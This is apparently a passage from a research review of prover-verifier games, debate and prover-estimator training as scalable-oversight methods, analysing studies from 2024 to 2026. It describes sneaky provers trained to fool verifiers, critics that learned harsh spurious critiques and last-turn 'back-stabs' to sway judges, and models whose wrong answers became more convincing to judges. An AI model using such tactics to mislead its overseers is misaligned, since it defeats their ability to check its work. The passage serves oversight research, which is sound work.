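Kirchner and colleagues show a solution from the prover trained with the smallest verifier in round 0. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father's age is the answer, 45. The prover opens with a long, repetitive passage about introducing "useful notations", then starts counting dollars and arrives at 385. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be fundamentally unable to check the solutions. If so, further rounds would not help, because the reward would have little to do with whether the reasoning is sound.

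The OpenAI researchers suggest that when the prover and verifier are the same size, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, which makes it hard for the verifier to become robust. Another possibility is that a verifier as capable as the prover can solve grade-school problems by itself and may read little more than the final answer. The reward would then be close to a reward for correctness alone, which produced accurate but unintelligible solutions in OpenAI's baseline. Under the first explanation, attacks should succeed quickly in every round, whereas under the second they should be slow to succeed from round 0, because the verifier would already be robust and have little room to improve.

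Kim and Lee's experiments also suggest that a verifier can be too small. Their main verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and their translator had 7 billion. In a preliminary experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, they found only limited improvements in legibility.

Some other choices mattered less. Training followed a similar course when Kirchner and colleagues used models that had no fine-tuning on mathematics. In their early experiments, replacing the verifier's pairwise loss with one that scores each solution separately did not change the overall dynamics.

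### How tuning affects the comparison

Kirchner and colleagues chose the data mixture for the main run by whether it raised robustness, then reused it for the gated reward and the other verifier sizes. They acknowledge that this could have made those variants look worse. The dip in the gated run and the instability of the smallest verifier may be partly due to a data mixture that didn't suit them.

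The researchers tuned the mixture separately for goodharting, again with the verifier at a thousandth size. Robustness still slipped back at that size, so tuning did not guarantee a steady rise. They used ChatGPT's defaults for settings such as the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The runs also used different stopping rules. Some ended each round when the attack succeeded or the prover's accuracy collapsed, while others used a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps. The runs with the smallest and the equal-sized verifier used 8,000. The researchers noticed no qualitative difference. However, a sneaky prover that stops as soon as it succeeds may leave the next verifier different examples from one that trains for thousands more steps, so differences in results between verifier sizes may partly reflect the stopping rule.

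Choosing a mixture because robustness rose also makes the rise itself less surprising. Suppose that the mixture had no effect and that the step counts for five rounds came out in random order. They would rise in every round only once in 120 runs. If the researchers tried ten mixtures with one run each, the chance that at least one would show an unbroken rise is

1 − (119/120)^10 ≈ 8%

With twenty mixtures, the figure is about 15%. If they required only that the last count be higher than the first, ten tries would almost certainly produce a success. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same bias in reinforcement learning generally. The bias grows with the number of settings a researcher tries and shrinks with the number of runs per setting.

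Chance probably does not explain the whole rise in OpenAI's main run, because the reused mixture also worked with a larger verifier. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting results only for the best settings found. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* recommends tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another. In OpenAI's game, following this advice would mean fixing the mixture, repeating the whole run with new seeds, and reporting the step counts from every repeat.

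## Prover-verifier and prover-estimator training, late 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's verifier scored finished solutions without asking the prover questions. From late 2024, other researchers changed this setup. Some let the verifier ask questions, others had the prover insert a single wrong step into a correct solution, and one team used separate models for solving and explaining. In 2026, two students at Harvard tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which the prover's opponent gives probabilities instead of arguing back.

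### A verifier that asks questions

Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier query a prover before giving a verdict, in a protocol they call nip, for neural interactive proof. In a variant called mnip, the verifier queries two provers that are trained toward the same verdict but cannot communicate with each other. Hammond and Adam-Day compared both protocols with the one-message game of Anil and colleagues, the Merlin-Arthur game, and a form of debate in which one prover argues for acceptance and the other for rejection.

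Hammond and Adam-Day trained each player with PPO for 5,000 steps to decide whether two graphs match, using ten seeds per protocol. Only nip improved, and its verifier came to classify the pairs almost perfectly. That verifier can pick a point in one graph and check whether the prover can name a matching point in the other. Debate and mnip also allow such questions, but Hammond and Adam-Day think this method is harder to learn with more than one prover. Accuracy under nip jumped once the dataset reached 10,000 pairs, so with less data nip would have looked like a failure, even though the rules and the good strategy were the same.

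The second task was to judge whether a Python program solves a programming problem. Each of the 4,877 problems had one correct program and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifier was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both trained for eight rounds of expert iteration, in which models attempt a task and then learn to imitate their own successful attempts. Each round used a tenth of the data. Like Kirchner and colleagues, the researchers restarted from the original models every round and trained them on examples from all rounds so far.

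Every protocol ended modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip gained the most, about 11%. Training does not explain all of that gap, because even before training the verifier was more accurate when it could question the prover than when it worked alone.

Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the trained players ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best. The measure is closer to soundness than average accuracy is, because it isolates consistent failures. But the verifier was tested with the same prover it had trained with, so a new adversary might have found other weaknesses. Hammond and Adam-Day published accuracy round by round, but no cross-play comparison.

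### Verifiers that stop discriminating

The code verifier tended to reject programs, both alone and in debate, and training strengthened this tendency. Hammond and Adam-Day traced this to how expert iteration filters its examples. Suppose a verifier sees 100 correct and 100 buggy programs, accepts 30 of the correct ones and rejects 90 of the buggy ones. Only these 120 right verdicts become training examples, and 90 of them are rejections. The 70 correct programs it wrongly rejected are left out, although it most needs to learn from them.

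Debate may have added to the bias because the prover arguing for rejection only had to point to one bug, while the other prover had to defend the whole program.

To remedy this, the researchers kept every attempt, right or wrong, in part of the data and replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one. That part shrank steadily from 80% of the data to nothing over the run. This greatly reduced the collapse. Average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others, but all of them had fewer programs that the verifier always got wrong, and debate improved especially.

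A verifier that rejects almost everything can produce a flat acceptance curve, but it is not at an equilibrium, because accepting more of the correct programs would increase its reward. The filter prevents it from learning to accept them.

Verifiers can also drift toward approving too much. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model both writes answers and judges them, so it can raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Without a safeguard, the model came to approve nearly everything. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps and ended well below where it had started.

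A frozen verifier cannot become more lenient in this way, but it can become less accurate. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trained a generator with a verifier that either learned alongside it or stayed fixed. The learning verifier's error rate dropped significantly, while the fixed verifier's rose as the generator changed. Neither experiment rewarded an opponent for deception, so a rising verifier error rate is not in itself evidence that an adversary has learned to cheat.

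### Planting a single wrong step

Two projects in 2025 moved the contest from whole solutions to single steps. In both, a generator corrupts a correct step, and an opponent tries to catch the error. The projects aimed to produce a good checker of mathematical reasoning without paying people to label every step.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a generator to corrupt solution steps and a critic to catch the errors. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learned their roles from examples. To check that a corrupted step was wrong, the researchers had another model finish the solution many times from the original step and from the corrupted one. The corrupted step counted as wrong only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the corrupted version. The critic then earned 1 and the generator lost 1 if the critic caught the error,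 and the rewards were reversed if it didn't.

The critic was stronger than the generator from the start, and updating both together widened the gap. In the second of two reinforcement-learning rounds, Chen and colleagues therefore matched the new generator against the original critic and trained on the results. The Merlin-Arthur experiments had earlier faced the same problem, with an attacker too weak for its opponent. The imbalance also makes win rates hard to interpret, because a generator can improve and still lose more often if the critic improves faster.

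The trained critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human-marked errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. This is good evidence that the critic got better at finding errors, but ProcessBench contains ordinary mistakes that weren't designed to fool this critic, so the gain does not measure how it would do against a determined deceiver. As with the NYU debaters, two rounds are also too few to show whether play would have converged.

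*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a longer adversarial training run and pays more attention to stability. The process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, received 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator, which tried to produce incorrect steps, received 1 for an error that the reward model accepted as correct, 0 for an error that it caught, and −1 if the step was not actually wrong.

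The generator and the reward model were both copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They took turns training, each making five gradient updates while the other stayed frozen, and the run lasted 5,000 steps. Unlike OpenAI's players, they carried their weights over from one turn to the next. Half of the reward model's examples were correct steps from the dataset, and the other half came from current and past versions of the generator, to stop the reward model from forgetting old errors.

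A program determined whether a corrupted step was wrong by comparing it with the original, using text similarity, algebra and numerical checks. A generator trained against such a program could also gain reward from the program's mistakes. For example, if the program labels a valid step as wrong and the reward model accepts that step, the generator receives the full reward for a correct step.

### Stabilising the updates

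Juneja and colleagues borrowed two stabilising methods from game theory. One is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, together with a bonus for keeping behaviour varied. The other is optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which changes the update rule. If F is the direction in which the players would ordinarily move downhill, the new rule for their joint settings z is

next z = z − step size × (2F now − F one step ago)

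Doubling the current gradient and subtracting the previous one amounts to a guess about where the gradient is heading. In the two-trick game, with the same step size of 0.1, the rule gives

next x = x − 0.2(2y − previous y)

next y = y + 0.2(2x − previous x)

The distance from equilibrium in that game grew by about 2% a step under ordinary simultaneous steps. Under the optimistic rule, the players still circle the equilibrium, but their distance from it soon starts to shrink by about 2% a step, halving roughly every 33 steps.

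The paper's convergence theorem is more ambitious. It argues that the penalty gives each player a single best strategy against any fixed opponent, that the game as a whole must then pull the players towards one equilibrium, and that the optimistic rule approaches this equilibrium at a steady rate. The middle step holds in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Juneja and colleagues stress that their game is not zero-sum, and in such games the step can fail. Suppose the two players choose numbers x and y and receive

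−x²/2 + 2xy and −y²/2 + 2xy

Each player has a single best reply to any choice by the other. But if both start at 0.1, each gains by increasing its number, which gives the other a reason to increase its own, and both numbers grow without limit. A stronger penalty would prevent this. Juneja and colleagues set their penalty to 0.01, with rewards between −1 and 1, and do not check in their proof whether that is strong enough. Their game may well avoid this runaway growth, but their theorem does not guarantee it.

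The training run also differs from the theorem in how the players update. In the theorem, both players move at once and adjust their probabilities directly, whereas the models took turns in blocks of five updates and adjusted billions of weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap in a footnote, saying that an equilibrium may exist without gradient-based training finding it, and that they do not claim to have found one. The paper therefore argues for convergence in an idealised game but does not measure it in the training run.

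The experiment that comes closest to measuring stability removes the stabilisers and records how well the resulting reward model guides another model, GPT-OSS-20B, through mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy of the guided model |
|---|---|
| Both stabilisers | 85.2% |
| No bonus for varied behaviour | 80.9% |
| Ordinary updates in place of optimistic ones | 79.2% |
| Neither | 78.4% |

These losses could come from unstable training or from stable but less effective training. Reward curves from several seeds would help distinguish the two, but the paper includes none.

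The paper shows how the generator's errors changed on one problem. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. At step 500, the generator counted three odd faces instead of two. At step 1,000, it doubled every number after an odd roll. By step 3,000, it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it averaged the two with equal weight and got 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

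These errors became harder to spot, which suggests progress rather than cycling. But three snapshots of one problem cannot show whether old kinds of error came back elsewhere, and Juneja and colleagues did not test late reward models against early generators or early reward models against late generators.

They did find that the finished reward model accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms do not alternate. They suspect that the generator was poor at inventing such errors, so the reward model never learned to catch them. A new attacker that started with examples of these errors might fool it quickly. The generator and reward model could even have stopped changing without fixing this weakness, because a generator that cannot produce an error gains nothing when the reward model misses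 it.

The headline result, a 3.4-point gain in the guided models' accuracy over the strongest trained rival, also needs some caution, because a plain average of the paper's benchmark scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. One of the rival's published averages cannot be right, because it is 7.6 points below another method's even though the rival scores higher than that method on four of the five benchmarks and only 0.9 points lower on the fifth.

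*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) also goes further in theory than in training. Its system has a searcher that gathers evidence and a generator that answers from it, which the paper interprets as a lightweight prover-verifier game. The analysis adds a sneaky searcher and works out how strict the generator should be about evidence at equilibrium. That equilibrium is a good outcome, but the analysis doesn't show that training would reach it.

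### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee designed their translator game to avoid OpenAI's legibility tax. In each round, they trained fresh copies of the translator and then of the verifier. One model played both the faithful and the sneaky translator, with a reward based on OpenAI's signed relative convincingness. A translator phase ended after eight passes through the data, or earlier if the sneaky translator's average score overtook the faithful one's on problems the solver had answered correctly.

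They completed eight rounds but published training curves only for the first two. The curves show the sneaky translator's slower progress in round 2 and the share of faithful translations rising to nearly 100%. On a separate test, 99.8% of translations kept the solver's answer. This metric clearly levelled off, but it was easy to satisfy because the faithful translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. A translator could score perfectly even if its explanations were poor or still changing.

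The mix of the verifier's training examples affected whether the game could cycle. OpenAI weighted all past rounds equally. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so round i counted in proportion to 2^i. By the end of round 8, the shares were as follows.

| Source of the verifier's examples | Share |
|---|---|
| Round 8 | 50% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 38% |
| Rounds 2 to 5 | 12% |
| Rounds 0 and 1 | 0.6% |

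Such a mixture adapts quickly to new attacks but gives early ones very little weight. It lies between OpenAI's even mixture and training on the latest attack alone. A few early examples may be enough to preserve a simple defence. Testing the last verifier on the first sneaky solutions would show whether they were enough, but Kim and Lee do not report that test.

They do print translations of one problem from the start and end of training. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The answer is 168. The untrained sneaky translator reached 210 through a confused passage and ended by predicting that the verifier would be "absolutely convinced". By round 8, it calculated that 126 books went out today and gave that as the answer, leaving out the final addition. This omission is harder to notice than a false statement.

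The faithful translator's round-8 solution leaves out the same addition. It calculates 42 and 126, then gives 168 as the answer. The two translators' calculations are the same until the final line, so a reader has to do the addition to know which is right. This is only one example, but it shows that a shorter translation is not always easier to check. A small verifier that can add two numbers may still accept a solution with a missing step.

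Kim and Lee describe their training dynamics as stable. The two published rounds support that description for the faithful translator's answers, but there is less evidence that the verifier was stable. Kim and Lee don't report repeating the training with other seeds or testing the final verifier against a fresh attacker.

Instructing an existing model to deceive would be an easier test to run, but a much weaker one. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model was trained for the game. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told that it was facing a weaker model and should keep up a convincing defence. The paper notes that these rates cover two particular strategies and do not bound what an adaptive prover could achieve.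 The difference between them also shows how much a few extra lines of instruction can change a measured fooling rate.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Ordinary debate is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments that the NYU team mentioned. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many smaller claims. At least one of them must be wrong, but nobody, including the honest opponent, can work out which.

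Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches a statement simple enough for a trusted judge to settle.

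If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims rated at 90% are true, so a prover should not be able to gain from the estimator's failure to find the flaw. The theory covers only stable arguments, meaning those in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not much change the verdict on the main claim. It also assumes that the estimator has learned to respond well to the way the prover splits claims.

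### A run in which the prover hardly moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built the prover-estimator game with questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Anthropic and NYU had used. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and were trained separately. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the trusted judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

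Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each claim in a batch. The estimator learned at every iteration, from the judge's verdicts. If p is the probability it gave to a subclaim, and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, its loss was

(y − p)²

The estimator's score is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the estimator reports the probability it actually assigns. The prover learned only every fifth iteration, through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, so it had at most 20 updates in the whole run, compared with thousands of steps for OpenAI's attackers.

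Little changed during those iterations. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend. Its Brier score had fewer extreme spikes than in a comparison where neither model learned, but did not improve steadily. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved, stayed almost perfectly flat. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have given similar results.

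The estimator may have reached 60% accuracy without using the story. If 60% of the subclaims were true, an estimator that always answered 60% would be right 60% of the time and have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In a debate that Guan and Hou print from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator's answers are near 50% at every level, although it was given the passage. In the same debate, the prover's subclaims drift away from the claim they are supposed to support.

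Using larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did not help. The Brier score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. If it used the same schedule, its prover was updated 24 times.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or collapse into equilibria that carry no information. The body of the paper does not support this. A prover that exploited the estimator should have earned increasing reward, but this prover did not. Converging on a new strategy would also have required it to move away from its old one. The abstract mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations, which the body does not contain.

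An estimator that answers 50% to everything may resemble the guessing verifier in Anil and colleagues' "flood-the-zone" failure. In that failure, the prover is unhelpful because helping would reduce its reward, but Guan and Hou's prover could have been unhelpful because it was a small model that was bad at breaking down arguments. Guan and Hou's own conclusion, that learning failed to produce calibrated estimators or adaptive provers, is closer to the evidence.

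Guan and Hou also argue that the failure is structural rather than a result of scale, but the limitations they list make this hard to accept. They used small models, limited computing power and shallow debates, did not directly train the models to split claims, and relied on a judge whose verdicts were noisy. They also say that they explored only a narrow part of what the protocol allows and did not measure obfuscation, the problem it was designed to solve. The run is useful evidence that the game is hard to train at this scale, but it doesn't show where training would lead once the players could learn the game.

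### Failure to learn and failure to converge

A flat curve can mean that the players have found their best strategies or that they never learned any. They may fail to learn because the training signal is too noisy, the model is too weak, or the updates are too few and too small, so better strategies exist but the players do not find them. This failure to learn is neither convergence nor cycling, which requires players to learn effective responses to each other and keep changing. The table shows how convergence, cycling and failure to learn would usually differ.

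| Outcome | Distance from the starting model | Effect of training one player against a frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Rises, then levels off | No further gain, because no better strategy is available |
| Cycling | Rises, then may vary or level off while play keeps changing | A clear gain, which disappears when the opponent learns again |
| Failure to learn | Stays near zero, or changes without improving play | Little or no gain, although better strategies exist |

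The last column shows why a single failed attack is ambiguous. A player that cannot improve against a frozen opponent may already be at its best response, or it may be unable to learn. Giving the attacker a stronger model, more training or examples of good attacks can help distinguish the two. A plateau in KL divergence is also ambiguous, because a player can keep circling at a constant distance from its starting point. Guan and Hou's prover is easier to interpret because it had barely left its starting point.

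They sensibly propose that future work first make the judge's verdicts reliable, then train the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims until it is calibrated, and then freeze it while the prover learns. Both players would train together only after that. If the prover improved against the frozen estimator but play became unstable once both were learning, the instability would come from the game itself.

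Training can level off for reasons unrelated to equilibrium, even with a single learner. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against fixed verifiers that made systematic errors. Depending on the errors, learning was slow, plateaued too early, or collapsed. Longer training did not reliably help. With a perfect verifier at every tenth step, stuck runs mostly resumed learning, while collapsed runs needed one at every second step. The same method can test a stalled prover-verifier run. If a few reliable verdicts restart learning, the players had not reached their limit.

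*Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026) gives another reason not to predict the outcome from the first few steps. A model looks at a Python function and either reports a bug, with an input that triggers it, or declares the function correct. Tests can confirm a bug but can't prove that there is none, so the model can bluff by declaring a function correct and be rewarded whenever the tests miss its bug. The paper compares rewarding a reported bug only if a checker confirms it with giving the reward by lottery. Even when both have the same expected reward at the start, training can end in honest attempts under the checker and bluffing under the lottery. Under the checker, the model gets better at finding real bugs, so honest attempts earn more reward as training goes on. Under the lottery, its bug reports stay as unreliable as they were at the start. The outcome depends on whether the model gets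 good at honest work before bluffing takes over, and a prover with 20 updates is still very early in that process.

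## Debate runs of early and mid 2026, in which persuasion outran accuracy

Guan and Hou's prover hardly changed during training, but in other 2026 runs the players quickly learned, among other things, how to sway the judge. In the clearest case, a debate training run by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), the proposer's answers became more accurate while the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The problems were mathematical, and the proposer wrote its own solutions, unlike the debaters at Anthropic and NYU.

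### A critic that condemned almost everything

Wells and colleagues used the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model as the debaters in a second. Neither judge was updated during training or had access to the reference answers. The researchers compared four ways of training the proposer.

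| Format | What the proposer and critic write | What decides the proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Solution | Judge |
| Two-turn debate | Solution, critique | Judge |
| Four-turn debate | Solution, critique, rebuttal, critic's final reply | Judge |
| Training on true answers | Solution | Reference answer |

The researchers expected training on true answers to do best and consultancy to do worst. With the Llama judge, both debate formats fell between the two. With the Qwen judge, the four curves stayed close together, probably because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run.

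In the four-turn debate with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly claiming that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. They call this the spurious-critique strategy. In the four-turn format, the critic also learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in its final reply, which they call a back-stab. The opening agreement presumably gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and the proposer had no turn left after the attack.

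The rules encouraged both habits. The critic earned reward only when the judge turned against the solution, whether or not the solution was right, and it spoke last in both formats. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for any critique that the proposer can identify as spurious, and final statements that both sides write at the same time. Simultaneous statements are easy to enforce, but the penalty requires someone to decide which critiques are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the critic can influence that decision too.

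Small judges may be especially easy to mislead. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study without training, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that the weakest judges tended to summarise a critic's argument instead of checking it. People may do better, since in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while results for weaker model judges were mixed. But those debaters had not been trained to win, so it is unknown whether people would resist a critic like the one in Wells and colleagues' run.

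### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

The proposer learns by comparing its own attempts, so it can improve with an inaccurate judge as long as the judge rates its right answers somewhat higher than its wrong ones.

At each training step, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each of 64 problems. For each problem, they subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its eight rewards. Training makes an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a proposer that loses seven of the eight debates still learns from the one it wins.

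Suppose the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts after hearing the debate, b the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and s the share of attempts that are right. Then

average reward = sa + (1 − s)b

right answer's reward minus the average = (1 − s)(a − b)

wrong answer's reward minus the average = −s(a − b)

judge accuracy = sa + (1 − s)(1 − b)

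The first three lines give the average signal the proposer gets. Its direction depends only on whether a is larger than b. The table below uses invented numbers, with six of eight attempts correct, to show what a harsher critic might do.

| | Before the critic turns harsh | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (a) | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 30% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 39% |
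| Average signal for a right answer | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Average signal for a wrong answer | −0.45 | −0.11 |

In the last column, the judge is right less than half the time, yet training still pushes the proposer towards right answers, though only a quarter as strongly. A judge that accepted every attempt would be 75% accurate on the same problems, but the proposer would learn nothing from it. Judge accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the proposer can learn, and a − b is a better one.

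The training signal also gets noisier. With the numbers in the last column, the judge rejects all eight attempts on about 24% of problems, and those problems contribute nothing to the proposer's training.

Further training could make this worse, because the critic gains by lowering both a and b and would do best if the judge rejected everything. All eight attempts at each problem would then earn the same reward, and so would all eight critics. Neither the proposer nor the critic could gain by changing its strategy, so they would have converged. The published run had not reached that point, because the proposer's accuracy was still rising.

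Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic may be acceptable when the proposer's solutions are all that matter, since a deployed model would probably write solutions with no debate afterwards. That is reasonable as long as a stays above b. But on the tasks debate is meant for, developers would need a sample of questions with known answers to check whether the judge still favoured correct work.

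### Controls missing from the run

The published curves come from a single seed. Wells and colleagues write that their other experiments agreed with these results, but that they had not yet done a larger analysis. They put the cost of a 100-step run of four-turn debate at about $250, so three seeds for each of four set-ups would have cost about $3,000. They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which may explain some of debate's lead.

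The rise in accuracy might have little to do with better mathematics. The researchers capped each piece of text, including the players' private reasoning, at 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues think they did this because the Qwen model had already largely mastered MATH and had to be weakened to leave room for improvement. A model under such a cap can gain accuracy just by learning to finish in time. Almost any judge would rate an unfinished solution poorly, so training with even a very poor judge could teach the model to finish. Testing the trained and untrained proposers without the cap would show how much of the gain came from finishing in time.

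The run also lacked a frozen-critic control, so we cannot tell whether the proposer benefited from facing an opponent that was learning or merely from having a critic at all. A frozen critic could not have developed the spurious-critique strategy during training. If it gave the same accuracy, then training the critic introduced that strategy without improving accuracy.

Wells and colleagues also did not report cross-play. Both the solutions and the critics changed during training, so giving critics from every checkpoint the same early solutions would show how much of the judge's decline came from the critics. Giving late solutions to early critics would show whether the proposer had become any better at surviving criticism. Wells and colleagues did publish transcripts of 20 random problems at six checkpoints, which readers can search for tactics that disappear and come back.

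Cycling seems unlikely in this game. In the two-trick game, the attacker abandons a trick because the verifier learns to guard against it. Here the judge was frozen, and harsh language swayed it regardless of what the proposer wrote, so training gave the critic no incentive to stop using it. The steady rise in rejected correct solutions is drift, and it will most likely end with the critic settling on abusive language.

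### A model that approved its own mistakes

The judge in Wells and colleagues' run came to reject too much. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the opposite error in a training loop with no opponent. The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Each iteration had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
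2. The same model judges each answer without seeing a reference.
3. DPO pairs an answer that the model accepted with one that it rejected for the same question, and makes the accepted one more likely.

Zhou calls this self-play because one model does both jobs. But unlike a debater in self-play, the model had no opponent to point out its errors, so it was in effect a consultant judging itself. Zhou acknowledges this difference, saying that the evidence applies to consultancy-style training and that debate is a separate mechanism.

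Zhou compared each final answer with the reference solution to find out whether the approved answers were right. Neither the judge nor the training program used this check, so the model could not learn to satisfy it. The table gives results on all 1,319 test questions. The first two rows are averages over three seeds, and the last two come from one seed.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
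| Answers the model approved | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the model approved | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Gap between approval of right and wrong answers | 31 points | 6 points |

The last row is again a − b. Wells and colleagues' critic pushed the judge's approval down, while Zhou's model pushed it up. Judged by win rate alone, Wells and colleagues' proposer appeared to be failing and Zhou's appeared to be doing well, although only the former was getting more answers right.

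Zhou had deliberately made the task hard, which limits what the flat accuracy shows. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Zhou rewarded it for correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so even a perfect judge could not have taught it much in this set-up. Approval did not inflate under that reward, so the inflation came from optimising for the judge's approval.

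Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. The same model answered and judged, so it could also have become more lenient, as the model in *Soft-SVeRL* did. Zhou ruled this out as the main cause by freezing the original judge and showing it wrong answers from before and after training. Its approval rate rose from 65% to 89%, and from 44% to 93% with the 8-billion-parameter model. Other companies' models were also fooled more often after training. Llama 3.1 8B's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and that of Google's Gemma 3 12B rose from 76% to 92%. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before, so padding does not explain their approval.

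Using several judges offered limited protection. Zhou trained the model against a panel of three judges from different families, all of which had to approve an answer. By the end of training, the panel approved 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The share approved by a larger judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### A plateau without correct answers

Zhou extended the loop to five iterations on a sample of 128 questions. Approval stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed about the same, with most answers still wrong. Nobody measured whether the way the model wrote its answers had also stopped changing.

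The training method may explain part of this plateau. DPO needs one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question. If each answer passed independently at the rates measured on the test set, about 94 of the 128 training questions would supply such a pair at first, but only about 29 would once the model approved 94% of its answers. With fewer pairs to train on as approval rises, the loop would slow down even if better tricks remained to be found.

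Zhou repeated the experiment with another model, Gemma 3 12B, using five seeds. In three of them approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two approval did not rise. Because results can vary this much between seeds, Wells and colleagues' single-seed result could be misleading, although they saw the same pattern with two different judges.

Zhou also found that a capable enough judge approves far fewer wrong answers if it must write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, and accept only a match. On the 128-question sample, the judge approved 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to solve the problem itself, and 1.2% when it had to write down its answer first. In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the model's answer. When that version was used as the reward during training,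 the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy still did not rise.

The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of these questions when it could reason at length. On harder programming problems, committing first made matters worse for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy helps little on questions the judge cannot answer alone, though a critic that points out the error might still help.

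### Imitating debate training by selection

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, examines whether the critic has to be trained. The group imitated training without updating any weights. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and critiques in advance, then calculated what would happen if each player chose more selectively among them.

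For each question the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That comes to more than 52,000 pieces of text and about $500 a question. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, gave each finished debate a probability that the solution was right. The team then applied best-of-N selection, with n draws from the pool. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance of selecting it is

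(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

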